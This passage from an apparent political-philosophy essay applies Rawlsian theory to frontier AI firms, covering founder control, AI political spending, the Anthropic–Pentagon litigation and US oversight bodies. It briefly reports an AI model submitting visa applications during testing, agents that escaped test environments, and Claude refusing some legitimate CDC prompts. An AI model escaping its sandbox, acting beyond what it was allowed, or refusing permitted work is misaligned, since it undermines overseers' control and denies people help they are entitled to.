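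A sceptic can reply that using data does not use it up, so later companies can use it too. Furendal answers that the first companies had a unique chance, because they collected human writing while it was abundant and cheap, before AI-generated text spread across the internet. He also suggests that training on such text might make later models worse. Models have improved greatly since he wrote in 2024, which makes this suggestion less convincing, but the advantage of having started early is easier to defend.

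Even if the argument works, Furendal accepts that it shows only that companies owe compensation, not that the public should control them. A tax could provide that compensation. Companies would owe it to people in every country, because people everywhere wrote the data. If the $50 billion stake in the example went to everyone in the world, each person would receive about six dollars. Furendal similarly argues that nationalising American companies would leave most of humanity with no influence over them.

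He has a different argument for changing who makes the decisions. Voters can influence AI companies through regulation, but they never authorised the people who decide what to build. He thinks this might justify public representatives on boards or public ownership of some developers. This argument treats a company's decisions as a kind of rule over the public, so it needs support from the test for political power. As an argument about property, his case is strongest for public dividends and fairly weak for public votes.

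### Are economic liberties basic after all?

A legislature can consider all these policies only if Rawls was right to leave productive property off the list of basic liberties. Robert Nozick rejected Rawls's approach altogether, and his theory implies that founders are entitled to what they create or receive in voluntary exchange, however unequal the result. John Tomasi's challenge is more awkward for a Rawlsian, because in *Free Market Fairness* (2012) he accepts the structure of Rawls's theory and argues that it supports strong economic freedom.

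Tomasi imagines Amy, a college dropout who works as a pet groomer, saves her money, gets a bank loan and opens her own shop. Running it is central to her idea of a good life. She could not live that life without a right to own and control productive property, so Tomasi concludes that the right is as basic as religious freedom. Many people don't want to run a business, but the same is true of practising a religion.

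If Tomasi is correct, a government could not limit this right for the sake of economic equality, because basic liberties take priority over it. He infers that justice requires something close to a free market, possibly with a safety net.

Layman agrees that economic liberties are basic and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Rawls gave the political liberties special protection because the use one citizen can make of them depends on how much wealth and power others have. Layman argues that economic liberties are like this too:

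1. If a person's ability to use a basic liberty adequately depends on her economic power relative to others, that liberty needs fair-value protection.
2. People can use economic liberty to pursue their idea of a good life only if they can effectively acquire property and use it as they wish.
3. How effectively they can do that depends on their economic power relative to others.
4. Economic liberties therefore need fair-value protection.

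To support the third step, Layman adds Andy, who has Amy's talents and ambitions and has inherited several million dollars. Andy opens a chain of luxurious pet spas and corners the market before Amy has saved enough to begin. They have the same legal freedom, but it is worth much more to Andy, partly because he has taken opportunities from her. Layman concludes that the state must tax and redistribute until people with similar talents and dispositions have roughly equal chances of succeeding.

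Frontier AI fits his example well. Furendal cites estimates that training Google's Transformer model cost about $900 in 2017 and training its Gemini Ultra about $190 million in 2023, roughly 200,000 times as much. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion in its offering. An able person without access to that much money has the same legal right as Musk to start a frontier developer, but almost no chance of doing so.

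But Layman accepts some advantages. He gives the example of a busy street corner where people want to give political speeches. Winning the corner in a lottery or waiting a week in line for it is fair, but buying it with family money is not. Musk's heirs would clearly be in Andy's position. A founder who made her money in an earlier business is harder to judge, because her advantage came partly from the activity in which she is now competing.

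Layman also considers whether it would be enough for everyone to have an adequate chance, even if some had a better one. He argues that markets might provide this for a while, but only as long as powerful people chose to behave well. To show the problem, he imagines a slave economy in which kind masters let slaves keep and invest most of what they earn. However prosperous the slaves were, their freedom would depend on their masters' wishes. The comparison is extreme, but the point about dependence applies to founders who promise to share their wealth, as Anthropic's have, because the people who benefit will have had no right to it.

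The weakest step in Layman's argument is the third. Andy's success may harm Amy, but businesses also create opportunities for others by lending money, buying supplies or selling cheaper tools. AI developers make it harder to start another frontier developer, but they also sell access to models that make it easier to start a small company. Influence over an election is closer to a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Another problem is that, as Layman accepts, fair economic liberty would replace Rawls's second principle, so the state might have to prevent an inequality that helped the poorest.

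Rawls's original view avoids this problem and can still protect much of what matters to Amy. She needs to be able to open and run a small business, and a legislature can secure that without giving the same protection to every form of corporate control. Tomasi may fairly object that Amy's shop would then depend on the legislature's goodwill. A Rawlsian could answer by adding a right to own a small business to the list of basic liberties, which would still fall well short of a right to control SpaceX.

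Even Tomasi's view gives founders' extra votes little support. Amy's freedom is the freedom to own and run her shop. A founder whose shares each carried one vote would still be free to start a company, own it outright, and run it as she liked until she chose to sell part to the public. The better argument for extra votes is freedom of contract, since nobody forced investors to buy Class A shares, and they could read in the prospectus how few votes they would get.

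That consent answers the investors' complaint fairly well. It does not bind people who never bought a share, whose strongest objections are about the founder's power over their lives and their government. If Tomasi is right, a legislature could limit founder control only to protect another basic liberty, so it would have to rely on those objections. If Rawls is right, it could also do so to benefit the least advantaged.

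## Testing for political power: influence over government and rule over the public

People who never bought a share in SpaceX or Anthropic might object to founder control. They might say that controlling a developer gives founders unequal influence over the state, or that running one is already a kind of rule over the public, because its decisions affect people who never agreed to them, regardless of who wins elections.

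Influence over government and rule over the public can exist separately. If Elon Musk sold all his SpaceX shares, he would lose his votes on its models but have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on politics. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are in nearly the opposite position, since they have no stake in the company but choose most of its directors. The remedies also differ, since a limit on political spending would reduce Musk's influence over the government without changing who decides to release the next Grok model.

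### Why Rawls protected political liberty in particular

The claim about influence rests on the fair value of the political liberties, which Edmundson thinks has two requirements. Citizens of every class should be about equally likely to acquire the skill and motivation for politics, and those who have acquired them should be about equally likely to succeed. Without the first requirement, a society could secure fair value by discouraging poor people so thoroughly that few of them tried.

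Rawls guaranteed fair value for the political liberties alone, even though he thought they generally have less value in themselves than freedom of thought and conscience. One of his reasons was that they protect the other liberties. A group that loses its say over legislation may soon lose its freedom of worship as well, which is why the philosopher Alan Thomas (2019), in *Edmundson on Neo-Liberalism*, calls the political liberties the "gatekeeper" to the others. Rawls also argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that the room for political influence is limited, so one person's greater influence leaves less for everybody else, which isn't true of prayer. And he expected citizens without real influence to become apathetic and resentful, and to lose some of their self-respect.

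He thought it would be a mistake to extend the guarantee to every liberty, because believers whose faith requires long pilgrimages would then get more public money than those who pray at home, and citizens would quarrel over whose convictions deserved the subsidy.

Rawls also used fair value to answer the common objection that the difference principle puts no limit on the gap between rich and poor. In the imaginary economy C, the poorest group gets 30,000 and the richest 150,000, while in a new economy, E, the poorest get 30,100 and the richest 50 million. The difference principle alone favors E because the poorest get 100 more. Rawls replied that nobody should apply the principle alone. If the richest group in E could use its money to dominate politics, E would violate the first principle and be ruled out before the difference principle was applied. A founder's fortune can violate the first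 principle in the same way, even if the poorest gain from it.

Fair value does not cap wealth as such. Rawls's proposed campaign rules are mostly meant to keep wealth out of politics, an approach O'Neill calls an insulation strategy.

### From domination to public ownership

Edmundson thinks that we cannot rely on insulation, and that Rawls should therefore have become a socialist. His argument has six steps.

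1. A just constitution must guarantee the fair value of the political liberties, because fair value is part of the first principle.
2. Economic advantage tends to turn into political influence, and people use their influence to gain more of both. Edmundson calls this the fact of domination.
3. Insulation will not reliably stop this. Legislators design the limits and judges interpret them, and the wealthy may already have influence over both.
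4. The delegates at Rawls's constitutional stage know these general facts. They also know that constitutional democracies have hardly ever tried to secure fair value.
5. Delegates should not gamble with a basic liberty when a safer arrangement is available.
6. They would therefore write public ownership of the economy's "commanding heights" into the constitution, and would not leave the question to a legislature whose members know what they stand to gain.

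Rawls accepted most of this. He described the fact of domination as common-sense political sociology and wrote that legal systems had generally tolerated inequalities of wealth far too large for political equality. American history also supports the third step. From *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976 to *McCutcheon* in 2014, the Supreme Court struck down a series of limits on political money, so a country can lose its insulation without any legislator voting to remove it.

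Edmundson also notes that a person's influence is hard to measure and citizens could argue about it forever, whereas they can easily find out whether the public owns a company. This matters for AI developers because outsiders cannot tell how much a founder's call to a minister achieved.

The weak step is the last one, where Edmundson says that if the public owns all the major productive assets and controls them democratically, it is reasonable to think that fair value is secure. But somebody has to run the assets, and he does not want the state to control them centrally. He points to a proposal by the economist John Roemer in which firms still seek profits, citizens receive those profits as a dividend, and the state steers the economy by offering easier credit to some enterprises. The officials who allocate the credit would have a great deal of influence. Edmundson's own account of domination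 applies to them, because he holds that people with unequal political influence tend to entrench it, whether or not it came from wealth.

A Rawlsian who rejects the conclusion, but thinks that insulation is unreliable and public ownership is dangerous, may have to weaken the guarantee of fair value. Edmundson points out that this would make welfare-state capitalism acceptable again, which the later Rawls was eager to avoid.

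### Thomas's alternative

Thomas agrees with Edmundson that the constitution must secure fair value and that the wealthy tend to bend politics towards their own interests, usually without conspiring. But he defends a different remedy, a property-owning democracy, in *Republic of Equals* (2017).

Thomas's main charge against a liberalism that drops fair value is that its defenders are reckless, because they accept a foreseeable risk of oligarchy in return for growth, even though they don't want oligarchy. He also doubts that the growth would arrive. He expects wealthy citizens who no longer need public pensions or hospitals to press for lower taxes, and large companies to seek profits from favourable policy instead of production. He also expects governments to protect the value of assets, causing repeated booms and crashes. If he is right, justice and prosperity require much the same policies.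 His argument depends on a series of economic predictions, though, and each is open to dispute.

Edmundson has two objections to spreading capital among private owners. To keep holdings equal, the state would have to restrict what people may sell, lend or give away, which takes away much of what it means to own something. And the agency that enforced the restrictions might itself become a political danger. Thomas could reply that fair value requires only rough equality, so the state can leave most transactions alone and prevent only very large holdings. For shops, farms and ordinary companies, this reply seems to me enough reason to prefer Thomas's view.

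Thomas's remedy is harder to apply to frontier AI. A developer needs tens of billions of dollars, so a property-owning democracy would have a few enormous companies with millions of small owners, like AT&T in the 1920s, rather than thousands of small developers. The remedy would spread the dividends but might leave control with the managers. To avoid this, citizens would need some organised way to choose directors, and the arrangement would then look much like Edmundson's.

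### AI money in American politics

In the 2026 cycle, American law lets a person give up to $3,500 per election directly to a federal candidate. It sets no limit on gifts to super PACs, which campaign independently of candidates. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help elect Donald Trump, and then led the new administration's effort to shrink federal agencies, some of which regulated his companies.

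The AI industry organised early for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own super PAC. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These were opening sums, so the campaign totals are probably higher.

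Lobbying costs far less. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, while Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million.

The sums are small relative to the donors' wealth. Musk's June holding in SpaceX, excluding his unexercised options, was worth about $820 billion at the offering price. If he gave a thousandth of that to a campaign, it would be $820 million, about eight times what Leading the Future started with. The same share for a household with $200,000 would be $200.

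Spending does not prove influence, since well-funded candidates often lose and donors like to back likely winners. Fair value concerns ordinary citizens' chances of influencing politics. Even if Anthropic's money and Leading the Future's cancelled each other out, a contest between two groups of rich donors would do little for a voter whose main worry neither group shares. Rawls objected that private funding lets the dominant interests narrow the debate before it starts.

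These figures support the claim that great wealth violates fair value, but they don't show anything special about AI, since a hedge-fund manager with the same money would face the same objection. The objection also applies better to the economic rights in a founder's shares than to the votes. Votes matter when a company spends its own money on politics, because the people in control decide how to spend other shareholders' money as well as their own. Musk owns about 45 percent of SpaceX's stock, so more than half of what the company spends on lobbying belongs to other people.

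A developer may gain a different kind of influence if governments come to depend on it. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how this could happen in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). Governments that want growth and fear their rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use it to buy up firms in energy and logistics, then become partners of the security services. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. He presents this as an unlikely, catastrophic case that depends on competitors struggling to catch up. If they can catch up cheaply, a government that loses one supplier will turn to another. Spending limits would not help, because the influence comes from the product and belongs to whoever controls the company.

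### What Rawls meant by political power

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls described political power as coercive power, which the state backs with sanctions such as fines and prison. People normally enter a political society by birth and leave it by death. In a democracy this power belongs to the citizens as a body, so they should exercise it, at least on fundamental matters, in ways they can justify to one another with reasons all could reasonably accept.

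Rawls contrasted the state's authority with that of a church. Someone who loses her faith can stop attending church, and the state will not punish her. She may also have a right to emigrate, but leaving would mean giving up her language, her family and the culture in which she grew up. Rawls concluded that freedom of conscience makes her acceptance of the church's authority free, but that a right to emigrate does not do the same for her acceptance of the state's.

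By this standard, an AI company has no political power of its own, because it can close users' accounts but cannot jail them. Calling its decisions "rule" therefore requires a wider definition.

### Companies as governments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that the state is only one example. She calls a government private when the people under it have no say in the orders and no standing to demand reasons for them. In her view, most American employers fit this description because they can dismiss workers for almost any reason, including what they say or do outside work. She argues that workers' freedom to leave doesn't change this, since Mussolini was still a dictator although Italians could emigrate.

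Anderson considers four remedies: making it easier for workers to quit, setting clear rules that limit managers' discretion, giving workers legal rights that no employer may override, and giving them a voice in how the company is run.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in a response printed in the same book, argues that competition for workers and the fear of bad publicity restrain employers, and that some rules about speech at work protect other employees. Another reply is that a democratic state already governs employers and can change what they may do, while nobody governs the state in the same way. Both replies are stronger for a software engineer than for a poultry worker in a town with one large employer.

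*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016), by the political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras, goes further. It builds on Robert Dahl's argument that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it must also be justified in governing a firm, because both make binding decisions for their members. Some object to the comparison on the grounds that shareholders own the firm and may govern it as they like. Landemore and Ferreras reply that owning shares gives nobody authority over the people who work there. Ferreras has proposed that firms have two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, with management answerable to both.

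Critics of the comparison between firms and states reply that firms face competition, have narrower purposes and cannot stop members from leaving. The comparison therefore seems to me a better argument for giving workers some voice than for requiring firms to copy a parliament.

Workplace democracy at a frontier developer would mostly help employees who already have bargaining power. Researchers can move to a competitor, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff got a board decision reversed without having a vote. Giving employees formal control would move power from seven founders to a few thousand well-paid people, and the public would be no better represented. Anderson's definition is more useful here than the proposal for two chambers because it applies to anyone who takes orders.

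### Releases, refusals and access

Applying the definition separates decisions that people usually lump together.

| Decision | Whom it reaches | Can they avoid it? | Does the company give them orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a researcher | Employees | Usually, by joining a competitor | Yes |
| Deciding what a chatbot refuses to do | Users | Mostly, by switching to another | Partly, through terms of use and closed accounts |
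| Offering a model only to chosen partners | The partners and everyone left out | Those left out cannot, until a rival matches it | Only the partners |
| Releasing a model that helps criminals | Anyone they might attack | No | No |

The company gives no orders to the people who are least able to escape its effects. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot may lose her savings to a thief who used one. Her complaint is serious, but it resembles that of somebody who lives downstream from a factory. The law usually handles such complaints with safety rules and compensation, rather than by giving every neighbour a vote on the factory's board.

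In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) thinks this understates the problem. She argues that a few companies train the models, own the infrastructure and change the rules whenever they like, while the people who live with the results have "no exit and no voice". Even users are less free than they appear, because they cannot take their history with one company's system to a competitor. Stanger would require companies to make that history portable, as phone numbers are.

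One of her examples is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its most capable model, Mythos, from general release and offer it to about 50 vetted partners. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm decided alone, without public deliberation and without having to answer to anyone. Anthropic was offering the model for defensive cybersecurity work, so its choice of partners affected who could repair their systems first. Customers of banks and patients of hospitals outside the group had no part in that choice.

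Stanger also compares the developers to the East India Company, which collected taxes, raised armies and ran courts for millions of people. The comparison goes too far because the company had the coercive powers that Rawls described, and AI developers have none of them.

Her case against self-regulation is better. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on content, and eventually committed more than $200 million to it. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme and rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board. Similarly, a developer might publish good principles for its model's refusals and appoint thoughtful people to review them, but users would still have no protection if the developer could dismiss or ignore the reviewers.

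Refusals deserve attention because one setting can limit what hundreds of millions of people may ask, which no editor can do. Rawls's concern for the media could extend to chatbots that many citizens use to learn about politics. Refusals can also affect the government's own work. In 2025, a general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nobody found that the company had meant any harm. But for a while, a private company's general rules limited what public health officials could do with the tool.

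A useful test is whether a public body can overrule the company. If a government can stop a release, forbid a refusal or order wider access, the company is making a private decision within public rules, even when the effects are enormous. If no public body can overrule the company on a matter that affects everyone, its position is close to political power, although it has no police. But legal authority may not be enough, because officials who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one, or cannot do without the supplier, have much less control than the law gives them.

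### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tested whether it had the final say over Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for two purposes. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, had been using special versions of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

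On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

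Hegseth's statement is a government's claim that a company is exercising private rule. The best case for it is that citizens elect a president to command the armed forces and a legislature to limit him, and nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive to add further limits. In a memorandum, the department also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and said the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

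The evidence did not support the fear that Anthropic could interfere remotely. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it, or see what the department asks it. To replace a model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the department test before use. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door. That left the contract, the company's influence over future versions, and the government's distrust.

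The approval role is harder to dismiss. According to an under secretary, Anthropic said in a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its two limits. The company had no technical means to enforce this. Still, letting a private executive decide during an operation whether to waive a limit would come much closer to political power than setting a fixed term that a buyer can read before signing, even if Anthropic meant the offer of exceptions as a concession.

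Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and had punished the company without giving it a fair chance to respond. She accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. She also noted that the department's threats contradicted each other, because the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger.

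The department had also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review actions taken under that law, and in April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during an armed conflict than to one company's financial losses.

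On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration as a security risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the reasoning. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic. The Act covers suppliers who might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use, and Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority gave the words their plain meanings, reading "manipulate" as to operate or control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to allow, and so considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

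On this reading, a company can be a supply chain risk because it openly keeps and is willing to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. Judge Karen Henderson made this point in dissent. She thought the Act was aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

The majority was interpreting a statute and did not decide whether Anthropic had political power. By the test of who has the last word, Anthropic did not have much. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers who would accept his terms, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that a government dissatisfied with a model can choose not to buy it. A refusal to sell becomes a kind of rule only if the buyer cannot buy elsewhere. The six months of continued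 use suggest that replacing Claude was inconvenient but do not show it was impossible.

The dispute also complicates Edmundson's remedy of public ownership. If the public had owned Anthropic, its managers would probably have answered to the same administration, and nobody in the company could easily have refused to help with mass surveillance, which would threaten the political liberties that public ownership is supposed to protect. A chief executive's terms of service are not a good safeguard either, since his successor could drop them. A just legislature would itself set limits on surveillance that both the company and the department would have to obey.

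On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not acted by 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 Act stands until the court decides.

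## Government posts that oversee frontier AI

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, excluded Anthropic from military contracts. His post looks like an office rather than property, because the law defines its powers, the Senate confirmed him, and a successor will take it over. A post like his also has to meet two of Rawls's standards at once. Some of the people with the most influence over AI policy hold no such post.

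### Two standards for one post

Rawls counts the right to hold public office among the political liberties, so a state post must satisfy the fair value of those liberties as well as fair equality of opportunity. Both standards compare people of similar talent and motivation. But fair equality of opportunity protects candidates for the job, while the political liberties also protect citizens who would never apply, by securing them a say over the policy that the official makes.

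Suppose a country chose its AI regulators by anonymous examination, and able candidates from every class passed at the same rate. The regulators then served for life, and parliament could not overrule or remove them. Every candidate would have had a fair chance, but the scheme would violate Rawls's first principle of justice, because he held that authority over basic social policy belongs to a representative body that answers to the electorate.

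If a president wins a fair election and then gives the top regulatory job to his brother-in-law, voters can vote the president out, but nobody else had a chance at the job.

The priority of liberty makes the life-tenured board much harder to defend. Its supporters would have to show that it protects citizens' other basic liberties better than an accountable board could, for example by preventing attacks that elected politicians would ignore. Arguing that experts would make the poor richer would not be enough.

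### Officials, advisers and auditors

Fair value applies fully to elected officials. Fair equality of opportunity adds little, since voters may choose for any reason and don't have to elect the best-qualified candidate.

Appointed regulators have to satisfy both standards. They are selected for fitness, so the selection should be open and the criteria relevant to the work. The first standard applies to who appoints them, who can remove them, and whether they must give public reasons. Selection is awkward in frontier AI because many of the people who understand the most capable models learned about them while working for developers. A government that insists on such experience will choose mostly from people who have friends at, and perhaps shares in, the companies they are to regulate. It could widen the pool by training its own experts, though this takes years.

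Fair equality of opportunity applies only weakly to informal advisers, because a president cannot hold an open competition for the people he telephones. But access to a president is political influence, and rich people get more of it, so the fair value of the political liberties applies strongly. It seems reasonable to require that advisers disclose their interests and that someone accountable actually makes the decisions.

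Private auditors have ordinary jobs, which should be open to applicants on the same terms as other jobs. The political liberties matter only when officials rely on an auditor's judgement in place of their own. If regulators know only what an auditor tells them about a model, she has some of the power of a public official and ought to have similar duties of independence.

### The American test for an officer

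Lawyers have had to work out when someone holds public power, because the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution restricts who may choose "officers of the United States". The president nominates the most senior officers, and the Senate must consent. Congress may let the president, the courts or heads of departments appoint lesser officers without the Senate's consent.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court considered the Federal Election Commission, which could make rules and bring lawsuits. Congressional leaders had chosen most of its voting members. The court held that anyone exercising "significant authority" under federal law is an officer, so Congress could not choose the commissioners itself.

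*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. One of them, chosen by agency staff, had fined Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, $300,000 and barred him from the industry. The Supreme Court found that the judge was an officer because he held a continuing position created by law and had significant discretion in taking testimony, ruling on evidence and punishing people who defied his orders. Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before a different, properly appointed judge.

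The test has two conditions, a continuing position and significant authority under law. Adding a question about practice turns it into a way of detecting power without office:

1. Does the position continue when the holder leaves?
2. What decisions does the law let the holder make?
3. What decisions does the holder actually make?

Someone whose power in practice goes far beyond his legal authority has public power that no office gives him. A court that considers only legal authority will miss this. The less authority the law gives an adviser, the less likely such a court is to find that he holds an office, even if whole agencies do as he tells them.

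### Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

Musk's work for the second Trump administration raised this problem. Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut spending and staff. Musk joined as a special government employee, a temporary status that normally allows up to 130 days' work a year. In February a White House official told a court that Musk was a senior adviser with no authority to make government decisions himself. Two days later, Trump told an audience that he had put Musk in charge of DOGE.

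Staff and contractors of the US Agency for International Development, which ran American foreign aid, sued in Maryland. In March 2025, Judge Theodore Chuang ruled that Musk had probably violated the Appointments Clause. The evidence indicated that Musk had decided to close the agency's headquarters and website, and no authorised official appeared to have made those decisions.

Ten days later a federal appeals court suspended Chuang's order. It thought Musk had probably acted as an adviser carrying out the president's policy, and that officials with the necessary authority had approved or ratified the actions in dispute. In a separate suit by a group of states, Judge Tanya Chutkan refused in May to dismiss the claim against Musk, who left the government at the end of that month.

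The Maryland case continued as a class action. In February 2026 the court refused to shield Musk from questioning under oath, according to *Judge Clears Way for Musk Deposition Over Dismantling of USAID* (2026), a press release from Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group on the plaintiffs' side. By then, courts had given two conflicting preliminary answers on whether Musk was an officer, but no final one.

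The appeals court's view depends on whether the officials who signed the papers made the decisions themselves. If they did, they held the office and Musk had influence, which Rawls's fair value of the political liberties covers. If they signed whatever DOGE sent them, their signatures hid who was governing. Either way, Musk had this access as a large campaign donor whose companies the government regulated, so the Rawlsian complaint about unequal influence still applies even if the plaintiffs lose.

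### Who oversees frontier AI now

The table compares the main public bodies. American officials can compel much less than their titles suggest.

| Body | How its leaders got there | What it can require of developers | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | The president named four officials, who all hold other posts that need Senate consent | Nothing in its own right | No |
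| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Appointed within the Commerce Department | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Nominated by the president, confirmed by the Senate | Documents and testimony in consumer and competition cases | Only as a remedy for illegal conduct |
| California attorney general | Elected | Compliance with the state's frontier AI law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No |
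| European Commission, through its AI Office | National governments propose commissioners and the European Parliament votes on them; career officials run the office | Documents, access to models and safety measures, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, in the EU market |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Appointed within a ministry whose head sits in Parliament | Nothing by statute; it tests models by agreement | No |

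The American centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A month later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order provides for government access to advanced models about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Developers may decline, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

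California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond California. One co-author is Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee who now works for the company, though nothing suggests that this changed the report's advice.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It is the only body in the table that can take a model off the market because of the risks it poses. By the test of who has the last word, a developer's decision to release a model is therefore a private decision under public rules in Europe, while in the United States it is closer to political power, at least until Congress legislates. The European arrangement is weak on the first principle because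 voters are several steps removed from the officials who would make the decision.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should control dangerous capabilities during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

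Five days later Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan (2026) writes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority or budget and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Ruberry (2026) adds in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury are also members.

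Leading this force is not an office under the officer test, because the law gives its leaders no power to decide anything in that role. Yet they have already given something like an order. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The force then told developers to report such incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

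A company could legally ignore the warning, but it would have reasons to comply. Ferguson's commission, which can demand documents, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Michael's department had already shown Anthropic what could happen to a company that lost its favour. The force's power comes from its members' other offices, and Congress granted that power for narrower purposes. A just legislature would either give the force defined powers or stop its members from using their other posts to enforce its requests.

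The White House's AI task force must report in February 2027 on the risks of AI and the government's responsibilities. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of those risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump had appointed Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to that council in March 2026. As members they have no power to decide anything, but they can help define the risks of their own products for the government, which few citizens can do.

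On 3 December the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. They are to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

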